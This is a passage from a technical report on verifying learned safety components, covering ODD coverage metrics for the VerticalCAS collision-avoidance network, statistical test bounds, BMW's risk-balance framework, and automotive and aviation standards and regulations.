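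The third step turns the physical relationships into constraints. A collision is possible only if the vertical gap can close in the time left. The aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 ft/min, or about 53.3 ft/s, and the study assumes that the other aircraft flies level. A near mid-air collision means a vertical gap of less than 100 ft, so with τ seconds left the largest relevant gap, in feet, is

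h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 τ)

With 10 seconds left, this is about 630 ft. At about 26 seconds or more, the entire altitude range is relevant. A second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

The fourth step sets the width of the bins. In principle, more critical regions get narrower bins, but the study used equal widths. Each altitude bin covered 30 ft, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. The last step divides the number of cells that contain data by the number of relevant cells. The data were 1.97 million rows from simulations the group had run for other purposes.

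| | Cells | Cells with data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the constraints | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| After the constraints | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The constraints removed 60.2% of the cells, including more than two-thirds of those that contained data, so coverage fell. The nearly two million rows were concentrated in a few cells, many of them irrelevant to a collision. The software lists the remaining 74,415 empty cells, and engineers can turn each into a new simulation. This list is probably the most useful result, since testers can use it to decide what to do next.

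Stefani and colleagues removed most of the cells before applying the constraints. They cut the original 55,296,000 cells to 192,000 by fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and merging the nine options for previous advice. If the other aircraft could also climb or descend, there would be 32 times as many cells, and the altitude constraint would exclude a smaller share of them because the vertical gap could close twice as fast.

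Stefani and colleagues argue that their constraints discard no safety-relevant combination. But the network also receives the previous advice as an input, so its errors may depend on that advice. The constraints also leave out aircraft that are moving apart, so no test covers the case where the network wrongly sends them back towards each other. The excluded encounters are harmless if the aircraft keep moving as they are, but the network's advice could make some of them dangerous.

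A cell counts as covered once a single data point falls in it, whether or not the advice was correct. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage "necessary but not sufficient for safety".

In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (August 2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues added a check that comes before the cell count. It compares each parameter's distribution in the data with a target distribution. They had no operational records from which to set the targets, so they assumed normal distributions for altitude and vertical speed and a uniform distribution for time.

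They first tried the chi-squared test, which checks whether data fit a distribution. The data had so many rows that the test rejected even the time values, which fitted almost perfectly. They replaced it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and Cramér's V, which adjusts the chi-squared statistic for sample size.

| Parameter | Bins with data | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
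| Own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |

The altitude data filled nearly 90% of the bins but still differed greatly from the target. Most of the data lay within 500 ft of the other aircraft's altitude, while the target spread over 2,800 ft in either direction. The size of the divergence depends partly on the study's choice to give each empty bin a probability of one in a million, since an empty bin would otherwise make the divergence infinite. The "good" rating is doubtful because, by the study's printed formula, a V of 0.17 would limit the total variation distance to about 0.08, which is too small for data so much narrower than the target. Stefani and colleagues also acknowledge that the failures partly reflect the broad target they had assumed.

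The new check treats each parameter separately, so data with the right shares of rain and darkness could pass it without containing any rainy nights. Counting cells would reveal that gap, but one rainy night would be enough for the cell to count as covered. Stefani and colleagues leave the number of samples per bin to future work.

### Deriving the domain from data

Developers can also reverse the process and define the domain as the region that their data already cover. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a bell-shaped function αᵢ around each recorded condition. It equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions combine into one score,

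α(z) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(z))

where the product runs over all the recorded conditions. A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Recorded conditions with close neighbours get wide bells and isolated ones get narrow bells, so one stray recording adds little to the domain. If the developer also has examples of conditions outside the domain, the algorithm narrows the bells until the score at each example is low enough. The threshold comes from recordings held back for the purpose. It is set so that a new condition from the same source has at most a chosen probability, such as 10%, of being wrongly excluded.

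Christensen and colleagues tested the method on data from VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart. In one experiment they removed a region from the vertical system's domain and measured what share of the points in that region each method still accepted. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of them. The new method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% once it had examples from the region.

With the 10% threshold, more than 99% of the validation points that the method accepted were inside the known domain. But it accepted only 59% of the points in the vertical system's domain and 46% of those in the horizontal system's, because the recordings didn't cover large parts of either domain.

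If a developer draws the domain around the test data, the tests will cover it well, but the domain will be smaller. This can be sensible if the operator is willing to keep the system inside it. However, the method finds conditions that are common in the data, whether or not they are safe. Christensen and colleagues note that a dangerous condition stays in the domain if it was recorded, and that they have not tested the method under distribution shift.

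### Turning coverage into a bound

An untested condition can have a far higher error rate than its tested neighbours unless something limits how quickly the rate changes. Suppose the error rate e(z) changes by at most K per unit of distance, and every permitted condition lies within distance d of a tested one. Let U be the highest upper confidence bound among the tested conditions. For any permitted condition z, with nearest tested condition z′,

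e(z) ≤ e(z′) + K · d(z, z′) ≤ U + K · d

The worst-condition error is therefore at most U + Kd. For example, if developers test at 50-metre intervals of visibility, no permitted visibility is more than 25 metres from a test. If the error rate changes by at most 0.01 percentage points per metre, it can be at most 0.25 points higher at an untested visibility than at the nearest tested one. If the highest tested bound is 1.00%, the bound for the whole range is 1.25%, however often each visibility occurs.

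This assumes that the testers know the visibility in each trial. If they know only that the trials fell in a 50-metre range, every trial could have been at the easier end, and the allowance doubles to 0.50 points.

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026), a survey of similar methods in control engineering, distinguishes between guarantees based on a limited slope, statistical guarantees, and guarantees based on structure, such as monotonicity. With monotonicity, far fewer tests would be needed. If errors could only increase as visibility fell, testing at the lowest permitted visibility would be enough. But errors do not always change in only one direction. The flashing emergency lights, for example, confused detectors most at short and long distances.

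K is the weak point of the bound, because comparing neighbouring tests gives only a lower limit for it. A narrow peak in the error rate between two tests would affect neither result. The slope can also vary across the domain. In the fog model described earlier, contrast falls about 50 times as fast per metre in dense fog as in light mist. If the error rate changed in proportion to contrast, a developer who measured 0.01 points per metre in light mist would have to allow 0.5 points per metre in dense fog. Tests 50 metres apart would then add 12.5 points to the bound in dense fog, compared with 0.25 in light mist, so tests in dense fog would need to be much closer together.

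Where the error rate jumps, no value of K is large enough. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes a helpful rule to test at both edges of every bin and wherever behaviour is known to change. A car that switches on its headlights at 1,000 lux would need tests just above and just below that level, with the bound applied to each side separately.

The number of test points needed also grows quickly with the number of parameters. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) uses the standard result that, in a domain of diameter D with m parameters, (2D/d)^m points are enough to put every condition within distance d of a test point. Halving d doubles this number for one parameter, multiplies it by 64 for six, and multiplies it by about a million for twenty. With twenty parameters, the bound is practical only if most of them barely affect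 the error rate and the developer can show this.

### How many tests each cell needs

U depends on how many trials the testers run at each condition. A component with failure rate p passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below p when this probability is at most 5%, which takes about 3/p trials without a failure.

A test set with one success in each of 1,000 cells has full coverage, and it shows with 95% confidence that the average failure rate over equally weighted cells is below about 0.3%. But it gives almost no information about any particular cell, because after a single successful trial the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 95%. For example, a component that fails half the time on rainy nights has an even chance of passing its only test there.

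| Failure rate to rule out | Trials in one cell | Trials in 1,000 cells | Trials for 95% confidence in all 1,000 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 300,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 million | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 million | 99 million |

The last column is larger because a bound on the worst-condition error requires every claim to hold at once, and a thousand separate claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, would include about 50 wrong ones in the worst case. Running even 30,000 trials in each of the 76,416 relevant cells of VerticalCAS would take 2.3 billion trials. All these figures assume that no trial fails, and a single failure raises the requirement by more than half.

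The trials must also be independent. Each row of the VerticalCAS data is one moment of a simulated encounter, so a hundred successive rows are much weaker evidence than a hundred separate encounters. The same applies to successive video frames.

Smoothness can reduce the amount of testing needed, because a test then also gives information about neighbouring conditions. Suppose an ODD permits visibility from 50 to 2,000 metres, K is 0.01 points per metre, and the developer can run 1.2 million trials. The calculation below uses 95% confidence for each tested visibility and assumes no failures.

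| Spacing | Visibilities tested | Trials at each | U | Kd | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 40 | 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.25 points | 0.26% |
| 10 m | 196 | about 6,000 | 0.05% | 0.05 points | 0.10% |

When the 40 tested visibilities are widely spaced, nearly all of the bound comes from the untested gaps between them, so more trials at those visibilities would barely lower it. Spreading the same number of trials over more visibilities lowers the bound by more than half.

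Random testing is an inefficient way to fill cells. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) shows that if M random tests fall with equal probability into C cells, the chance that at least one cell stays empty is at most C(1 − 1/C)ᴹ. Reducing that chance to 5% for 1,000 cells takes about 9,900 tests, nearly ten times as many as a planned test set would use. When cells are not equally likely, the rarest one matters most. A cell that accounts for one encounter in 100,000 takes about 300,000 random encounters to reach with 95% probability.

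### Complete coverage or sampling by exposure

Developers with a limited budget can spread their tests over every cell or test each condition about as often as it occurs in operation. Stefani and colleagues require data in every relevant cell, however rare, because the European aviation regulator, EASA, asks for evidence that the tests leave no gaps in the domain. The main technical reason to cover every cell is that how often each condition occurs can change. If a fleet moves to a wetter city, it will encounter the rainy cells more often, and the test results for those cells will remain useful as long as the kinds of images in them stay the same.

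Wiesbrock, by contrast, argues that combinatorial test sets, which try to include many combinations with few tests, give no valid error rate because they have no connection to the place of use. For example, the four-cell detector's raw average error rate is 0.75% with equal numbers of tests in each cell, but 0.31% under the original test mix. The higher figure is correct only for a fleet that meets all four conditions equally often.

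*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) combines the two approaches. It divides the classifier's inputs themselves into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer, then estimates the error in every cell and weights it by exposure. A follow-up, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), supports the assumption of one correct answer per cell by observing that images with different correct answers tend to be well separated in common datasets. But even the example with only two input values has 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, so nobody could list the cells for a camera image.

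Weighting works well when there are few declared cells. Suppose the developer of the four-cell detector runs 10,000 tests. The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, when the tests follow the original mix and when each cell gets 2,500 tests.

| | Tests follow the mix | Equal numbers, then weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, 0.31% | 0.055 | 0.053 |
| Rainy-night error, 2.0% | 0.63 | 0.28 |

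Running the same number of tests in each cell estimates the average error rate as precisely as sampling by exposure, and the worst cell's error rate more than twice as precisely, because the rare cells contribute a large share of the errors. The developer can also recalculate the average for a new city by reweighting the cells, without running more tests. With only a handful of cells, the developer has little reason to sample strictly by exposure.

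The conflict arises again when there are too many cells to test each one properly. If the untested cells together make up at most a share u of encounters, they can add at most u to the average error, even if the component always fails in them. In the four-cell example, the exposure caps gave a bound of 0.605%. If untested conditions could account for a further 0.05% of encounters, the bound would rise to at most 0.655%. A developer who has reliable exposure figures can therefore leave very rare cells untested and still limit how much they could add to the average error.

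With billions of cells, engineers can't reduce testing by skipping the rare ones. Nearly every encounter falls in a cell that is rare by itself, so the untested cells would add up to most of the driving. The allowance for untested cells also limits only the average error. A component could always fail for road users in an untested cell, which would make the domain's worst-condition error 100%. Stefani and colleagues would let engineers leave out improbable cells, but only if the certification authority accepts it.

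## What the standards and regulators ask for

The authority that approves a system decides, based on standards and regulations, whether the developer may leave an improbable cell untested. The main standards and regulations for learned components require a description of the operational design domain (ODD), evidence that the tests represent it and, in some cases, a limit on how often people get hurt. None of them sets an ambiguity radius or requires the developer to state one. A few of the numbers involved are close to a radius, and a developer can convert at least one of them into one.

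### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, covers faults such as a failed chip or a programming error. But a pedestrian detector can miss a pedestrian while every part of it works as built. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers such cases. Its term for the underlying weakness is "functional insufficiency", which can be a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody included, or a limit of the technology, such as a sensor with too short a range. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

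A note in ISO 21448 extends the ODD to the condition of the system, including the capability of its sensors. A developer could therefore declare a limit on lens dirt, provided the vehicle can measure it. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver switching the system on outside its ODD. Developers therefore have to consider some deployments in which conditions outside the permitted set S have nonzero probability.

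ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to shrink the two hazardous areas. Under clause 10 they evaluate known scenarios, checking sensing, planning and actuation as well as the whole system. Under clause 11 they evaluate the remaining risk from hazardous scenarios they haven't identified. A planned test of every cell is good evidence for clause 10 but weak evidence for clause 11, because an unknown hazard can lie inside a cell that has already been tested.

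The developer also sets an acceptance criterion and a validation target that would show the criterion is met. ISO's examples, with placeholders for the numbers, are one accident per X km for the criterion and Y hours of driving without hazardous behaviour for the target. If the criterion for a lane-keeping system were one failure per 1,000 hours, about 3,000 hours without a failure would support it with 95% confidence, but only for the mix of roads and weather in those hours. The standard notes that the target depends on the market and the operational scenarios. That is a reason to choose a new target for a new market, but the target doesn't limit how far the mix of roads and weather may change afterwards.

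### From an injury rate to a sensor's error rate

An acceptance criterion applies to the whole vehicle, but a robust guarantee for a detector needs a tolerable error rate for that detector. ISO 21448 suggests that developers of Level 3 systems and above derive the detector's error rate from the vehicle's acceptance criterion. Werling, Faller and colleagues complain in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (2025) that the standard "stays vague on how to accomplish that" and only mentions the essential statistical methods.

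ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, doesn't fill this gap. It moves the emphasis from program code to data and tools. For the ODD, a developer mainly has to show that the datasets are complete and represent the intended use, with evidence that includes checks on the data and tests of the trained model. But as Werling and colleagues point out, the specification assumes that someone has already derived the model's target error rates from the vehicle-level criterion. These targets are also rates under a single distribution.

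BMW had to do the derivation for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. Werling and colleagues describe the framework used for the system's development and regulatory approval. They simplified the numbers in their examples, so the figures below illustrate the method, not BMW's results.

The framework starts with a product definition that includes the ODD. In the example, the system works on German motorways by day, at night and in tunnels. It hands over to the driver in rain, near roadworks, before an exit and when the jam clears. The acceptance criterion is a positive risk balance, which means that switching the system on must reduce the average rate of injuries:

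k · λ(system) < λ(human)

Here λ is the number of injuries per hour at a given severity, and k is a safety factor greater than 1. If people driving in such jams suffer 140 severe and 10 fatal injuries in a billion hours, the human rate of severe or fatal injuries is 1.5 per 10 million hours. Test driving alone would need about 20 million hours without such an injury to show that a system is no worse. A narrower ODD can make the criterion stricter, because people may also have fewer accidents in the conditions that remain.

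Next, engineers list hazard scenarios and the vehicle behaviour that would make each one dangerous. They leave out causes such as rain at this stage, which keeps the list manageable. Each scenario then gets an estimated injury rate:

injury rate = (scenarios per hour) × P(dangerous behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

Some scenarios need no countermeasure. A tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead would happen about 6 times in a billion hours, so even a system that never reacted would add only 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours.

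A vehicle stopped partly in the lane is far more common, occurring about once every 50 hours. If the system never reacted, every encounter would end in a collision, and a tenth of the collisions would be fatal. To keep deaths from this scenario to 1 per billion hours, the system may fail in at most 5 of every 10 million encounters. Testing the complete system to that level would take about 2 million encounters without a failure, more than a test track or a fleet can supply.

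### Two sensors out of three

BMW addresses this with redundancy. The system makes a separate braking decision from the data of each of three sensors (a camera, a radar and a LiDAR), and the car brakes only if at least two of those decisions are to brake. An error in one sensor therefore can't by itself make the car miss an obstacle or make an unnecessary emergency stop.

Suppose testers stage 1,000 representative encounters, and the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. Werling and colleagues estimate each miss probability as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), so that a sensor with no misses doesn't get a probability of zero. The three estimates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same obstacle is

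p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters. That estimate is still 22 times the rate that the blocked-lane scenario allows. But if the sensors' misses were independent, about 2,450 encounters without a miss by any sensor would be enough to demonstrate the allowed rate, instead of 2 million.

Almost all of this saving depends on the independence assumption. Suppose that the misses all occur in the 1% of encounters that share some condition, such as heavy spray, and that the sensors miss 10%, 20% and 30% of obstacles in those encounters. Their overall miss rates are practically the same as before, but the system fails about 90 times as often.

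| Assumption about the sensors | Probability that at least two miss |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 1.1 in 100,000 |
| All failures fall in a shared 1% of encounters and are independent there | 98 in 100,000 |
| No assumption about dependence | at most 300 in 100,000 |

A thousand staged encounters might not reveal the difference, because in the second row there is more than a one in three chance that they would contain no double miss. The shared condition also makes the system sensitive to exposure, because double misses become twice as common if spray does.

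Werling and colleagues make the assumption only for a first analysis. They justify it on the grounds that the sensors use different physical principles and each channel is trained on a separate dataset. As a counterexample, they note that radar and LiDAR can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background. They therefore estimate miss rates separately for each scenario and then look for conditions that affect several parts of the system at once.

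### Finding the conditions that matter

The statistical analysis uses the declared limits of the ODD in a step called factor screening. Sensor experts list everything that might affect a result, such as the distance at which a sensor detects an obstacle. The ODD gives the range of each factor, and track tests show which factors have a real effect. Engineers record the raw sensor data so they can run new software on it without repeating the drives.

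One example has four factors that might matter: how far the stopped car is offset from the sensor, its angle, the speed of BMW's car and precipitation. A team first changes one factor at a time from a baseline where all four are low. It tests each of the five settings 20 times, and in these 100 tests only offset and speed appear to matter. The team then tests all 16 combinations of low and high values six times each. These 96 tests show that angle also has an effect and that it interacts with speed.

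The data came from a formula that Werling and colleagues chose, so the correct answer is known. In that formula, the effect of the angle cancels out exactly at low speed, so changing one factor at a time from a low-speed baseline could never have revealed the effect, however many repeats the team ran.

Screening can provide evidence that most parameters barely affect the error rate, which a bound over many parameters needs. It relies on the "sparsity of effects" principle, the observation that a few factors and simple interactions usually explain most of a system's behaviour. Screening can't find a factor that nobody listed. Testing each factor at two levels can also miss a peak in the middle of the range, like the one that flashing emergency lights produced in detectors' confidence.

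Engineers keep even a weak factor if it affects several parts of the system. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so late detection and long braking distances tend to occur together. Treating them as independent would underestimate the risk. BMW represents such links in a Bayesian network, the same kind of graph that Wiesbrock uses to model exposure.

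### Simulating the remaining risk

The network needs a distribution for each factor. BMW takes many of these from its customers' cars, which record traffic situations with an older generation of sensors. Engineers fit a curve to each factor separately and link the factors with a Gaussian copula, a formula that adds correlations without changing the individual curves. In the blocked-lane example, 72% of the obstructing vehicles are cars and 28% are trucks, and the correlation between a vehicle's offset and how far it juts into the lane is 0.24.

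This gives a single distribution of exposure rather than a set of possible ones. Werling and colleagues ignore the sampling error in these curves because the fleet supplies so many observations. They are more careful with the sensors, where data are scarce. They model complete misses and also detection distance, which they regress on the screened factors. In their example, the factors explain about 48% of the variation in the logarithm of the distance, and they treat the rest as random noise. That noise includes the effects of every unrecorded condition, so the model is right only if those conditions are as common in deployment as they were on the test track.

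A stochastic simulation then combines the parts:

1. It draws a traffic situation from the exposure model, and a detection distance for each sensor.
2. It takes the middle of the three distances at which the sensors would trigger braking, because that is when the second sensor agrees.
3. It subtracts the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and calculates the speed at impact from v = √(v₀² − 2ad), where v₀ is the initial speed, a the deceleration and d the remaining distance.
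4. It converts the impact speed and the masses of the vehicles into a probability of injury.

A car that brakes at 7 m/s² from 60 km/h stops in about 20 metres. If it starts braking only 15 metres from an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h. Modelling the distance at which braking starts as a continuous quantity therefore accounts for late braking that still reduces injury, which a simple count of misses would not.

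After 100,000 simulated encounters, the estimated probability of a severe or fatal injury per encounter is 5.6 in 100,000, plus or minus 1.1. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.12 injuries per million hours, more than seven times the allowance for all scenarios combined. The margin of 1.1 covers only the randomness of the simulation, so more samples would shrink it even if the exposure model described the wrong traffic.

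In the example, sensitivity analysis shows that the risk depends mostly on the car's own speed and that more accurate braking control would hardly reduce it. Lowering the car's general speed limit would make the product much less useful. But the fleet data show that vehicles stop across the lane mainly when the neighbouring lane is congested, so the engineers limit the car's speed relative to the traffic beside it. This works like an ODD limit that depends on another condition, such as a lower top speed in rain.

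An analyst could use the same model to study distribution shift by raising the share of trucks or the rate of blocked lanes and recalculating injuries. This would show which exposures need a firm cap, just as the rainy-night cap mattered most for the four-cell detector. Werling and colleagues use sensitivity analysis mainly to improve the design and decide where to collect more data.

They leave later changes in traffic to field monitoring. They acknowledge that they may have overlooked a scenario and that scenarios can become more or less frequent over time, possibly because of automated cars themselves. In their example, a team watches around the clock for clusters of emergency stops and can shut the system down on a stretch of road. They report that the BMW system is performing within expectations but give no figures.

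### A safety factor as a radius

The safety factor k in BMW's criterion can serve as an ambiguity radius, although Werling and colleagues don't use it that way. Let h(z) be the system's injury rate under condition z, and suppose that no condition becomes more than k times as common in deployment as in the exposure model, so that q(z) ≤ k · p(z) for every z. Then

injury rate under Q = Σ q(z) · h(z) ≤ k · Σ p(z) · h(z) < λ(human)

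A limit on the largest ratio q(z)/p(z) also defines an ambiguity set, although this ratio isn't one of the three measures introduced earlier. If no condition more than doubles its share, a system that beats the human rate by a factor of 2 in the modelled traffic will still beat that rate.

The requirement on the ratio is stricter than necessary. In the four-cell example, the worst mix under the exposure caps has three times as many rainy nights as the test mix, yet the average error rises only from 0.31% to 0.605%, a factor of 1.95. A safety factor of 2 would have been enough. But this argument covers only between-condition shift, since it assumes that h(z) stays the same. It also fails for any condition that the exposure model left out, because the ratio is then infinite. Werling and colleagues introduce k only as a precaution and don't suggest a value. If a developer stated a value and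 the exposures behind it, others could check the developer's claim about shift.

### Completeness and proof in aviation

The machine learning guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, addresses completeness and representativeness in two objectives, DM-08 and LM-16. Complete data leave no gaps in the ODD, and representative data follow the distribution expected in operation. The coverage method that Stefani and colleagues tried on VerticalCAS provides evidence mainly for completeness, and their later comparison with a target distribution addresses representativeness. It is sensible for EASA to ask for both, since data can meet one requirement and fail the other. However, representativeness refers to a single expected distribution, not a set of possible ones.

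EASA also asks for generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. The usual bounds shrink as the sample grows, like the finite-sample radius, but they assume that the new data come from the same distribution. They therefore do not cover a shift in conditions, such as an unusually wet autumn.

Work on formal methods, which use mathematical proof in place of testing, includes a number closer to a true radius. The 2023 ForMuLA report by EASA and the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace examines these methods using the example of a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing. One property to prove is stability, meaning that if the inputs change by at most δ, the estimate changes by at most ε.

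If such a proof covers every input in the domain, it guarantees that any deployment distribution within an ∞-Wasserstein distance δ of the test distribution shifts the distribution of the estimates by at most ε. A proof around selected inputs covers only the neighbourhoods of those inputs. In either case, engineers have to get δ from another source, such as measurements of sensor noise.

For now, formal methods mostly cannot verify systems that rely on cameras. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that these methods can certify some networks against narrow classes of change, such as pixel changes whose total stays below a limit, but do not scale to large networks. Even where they work, the changes they cover do not describe rain or a new kind of vehicle well. Verification therefore has to rely on tests of coverage and error rates.

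### Arguments in place of pass marks

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but sets no pass mark for any of this. The National Academies explain that the case has to cover everything from design decisions to test procedures. The third edition, from 2023, added autonomous trucks. The standard contains long, non-exhaustive lists of prompt elements, which are topics the developer has to consider. For the ODD, the developer must argue that the definition covers the relevant conditions and that the vehicle stays safe when it leaves them, even unexpectedly. A claim that D(Q, P) ≤ r would fit into such a case, with exposure records and held-out conditions as evidence, but a developer can also write the case without that claim.

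The new United Nations rules take a similar approach. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. They are a global technical regulation, No. 26, and UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries recognise one another's approvals. Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it becomes binding unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

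Manufacturers must describe the ODD, including its geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They also need a safety management system, a safety case, and a process for monitoring vehicles in service and reporting incidents. The regulations rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle-rules tracking site GlobalAutoRegs.

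Automated driving systems must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) treats this as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. Like BMW's risk balance, the requirement sets a standard for the outcome but does not specify how much traffic may differ from traffic in the tests.

There is a good case for setting goals this way, because a traffic-jam assistant and a city robotaxi face such different conditions that no single test would suit both. Werling and colleagues make a related argument against ISO 26262, which assigns integrity levels from fixed tables that have a tolerable risk built in. Human accident rates vary from one ODD to another, so the same tables can be too strict in one domain and too lenient in another.

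But goals are harder to check. A British paper from September 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, are more specific and include parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for judging validation results. Werling and colleagues propose a revised or new standard that links each integrity level to a failure probability and lets the tolerable risk be set separately. A modest addition for distribution shift would be to require manufacturers to state the range of exposures over which their claimed injury rate holds. Manufacturers would keep the freedom of a goal-based rule, and the authority could compare their statements with fleet logs.

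### When a new city needs a new safety case

The UN working groups have dealt with distribution shift most directly in a dispute over the wording of a guidance document that accompanies the two regulations. Part of it covers what happens when a manufacturer extends its service to a new area. In an early draft, one condition was that the area should bring "no new behaviours or traffic flows". In April 2026, WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, proposed replacing this with "no new behaviours or traffic flows density or dynamic element types", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). WMG also wanted to add traffic behaviour to a sentence about traffic laws, because the ODD doesn't define traffic behaviour.

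Under the text that emerged over the summer, a manufacturer may not have to change the ODD for a new area within its existing bounds, provided it has considered the conditions there, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). If the traffic laws or traffic behaviour differ from those the system has shown it can handle, the manufacturer must amend the safety case. The forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), and the description of the ODD is already listed for the next phase of work.

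This division is sensible because a deployment can stay inside S and still invalidate the evidence. The guidance gives no threshold for how different the behaviour has to be, so the manufacturer has to judge. In a city where motorcyclists ride between queuing cars, for example, every declared parameter could be within its limits. The manufacturer would have to amend the safety case only if someone noticed that the tests had not included such motorcyclists.

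## Conditions inside the domain that were never modelled

A developer cannot include motorcyclists riding between queuing cars in the operational design domain (ODD), or test for them, until somebody has thought of them. To allow for conditions that nobody has thought of, the developer needs to know how an ODD declaration comes to omit them and how often vehicles meet new ones.

### How a declaration leaves conditions out

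Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues sort the data that a learned aircraft component can receive into six categories (*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*). Their example is a take-off component with a declared speed range of Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitude range of −1,300 to 15,000 feet.

| Category | Meaning | Take-off example |
|---|---|---|
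| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter is at its limit | Top permitted speed at a middling altitude |
| Corner case | Limits of several parameters meet | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Outlier | Data outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Data that appear to be inside because of an error, such as a wrong unit | The same outlier, recorded as 2,000 ft |
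| Novelty | Data inside the declared limits that a missing parameter would have excluded | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, if the model responds as it would at Mach 0.225 |

Novelty data usually arise because the ODD has too few parameters. They satisfy every declared limit, so a runtime monitor that checks only those limits will accept them. Kaakai and colleagues also describe the opposite mistake, where a missing parameter makes acceptable data look like outliers. That mistake usually reduces the service the operator can provide without putting anyone at risk.

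Classifying a condition as a novelty implies that the developer should have excluded it from the domain, but exclusion is sometimes impossible. A robotaxi that uses freeways will encounter closed lanes, so its developer has to make sure it stays out of them.

An ODD can miss a condition in four ways, the simplest of which is a missing attribute. The motorway specification limits the rain rate but not the depth of water on the road, so it permits 110 km/h on a flooded road once the rain has stopped.

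An attribute can also be present but too coarse. The entry "road_type: motorway" applies to both an open lane and a lane behind a row of cones. Illuminance without the direction of the sun is also too coarse.

Two conditions may each be harmless alone but dangerous together. A car might correctly steer around obstacles and keep out of coned-off lanes, but fail when the way around an obstacle leads between the cones. An ODD can exclude a dangerous combination, for example by setting a lower speed limit in rain, but only after the developer has identified it. If the ODD declares both attributes, testing every combination of their values has a good chance of finding the problem, but such testing would reveal a missing attribute only by luck.

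The system's use or surroundings can change after release. Kaakai and colleagues note that heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the designers never meant to exclude these aircraft, they missed a requirement and will discover the omission only once the system is in operation. The system then operates at up to Mach 0.5, although its specified domain still ends at Mach 0.4.

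Checklists help with the first two problems. A well-known one appears in Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik's *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019). Besides weather and terrain, it includes local driving customs, the freshness of map data, and temporary departures from the map such as construction zones. Koopman and Fratrik also ask developers to state which rare things, such as toll booths and police traffic stops, are in scope. But a developer who has considered fifty attributes one by one may have considered few of their 19,600 possible three-way combinations.

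### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept the car away, and nobody was hurt, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they might slow but not stop when they detected a flooded lane, according to its filing with the American vehicle-safety regulator (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

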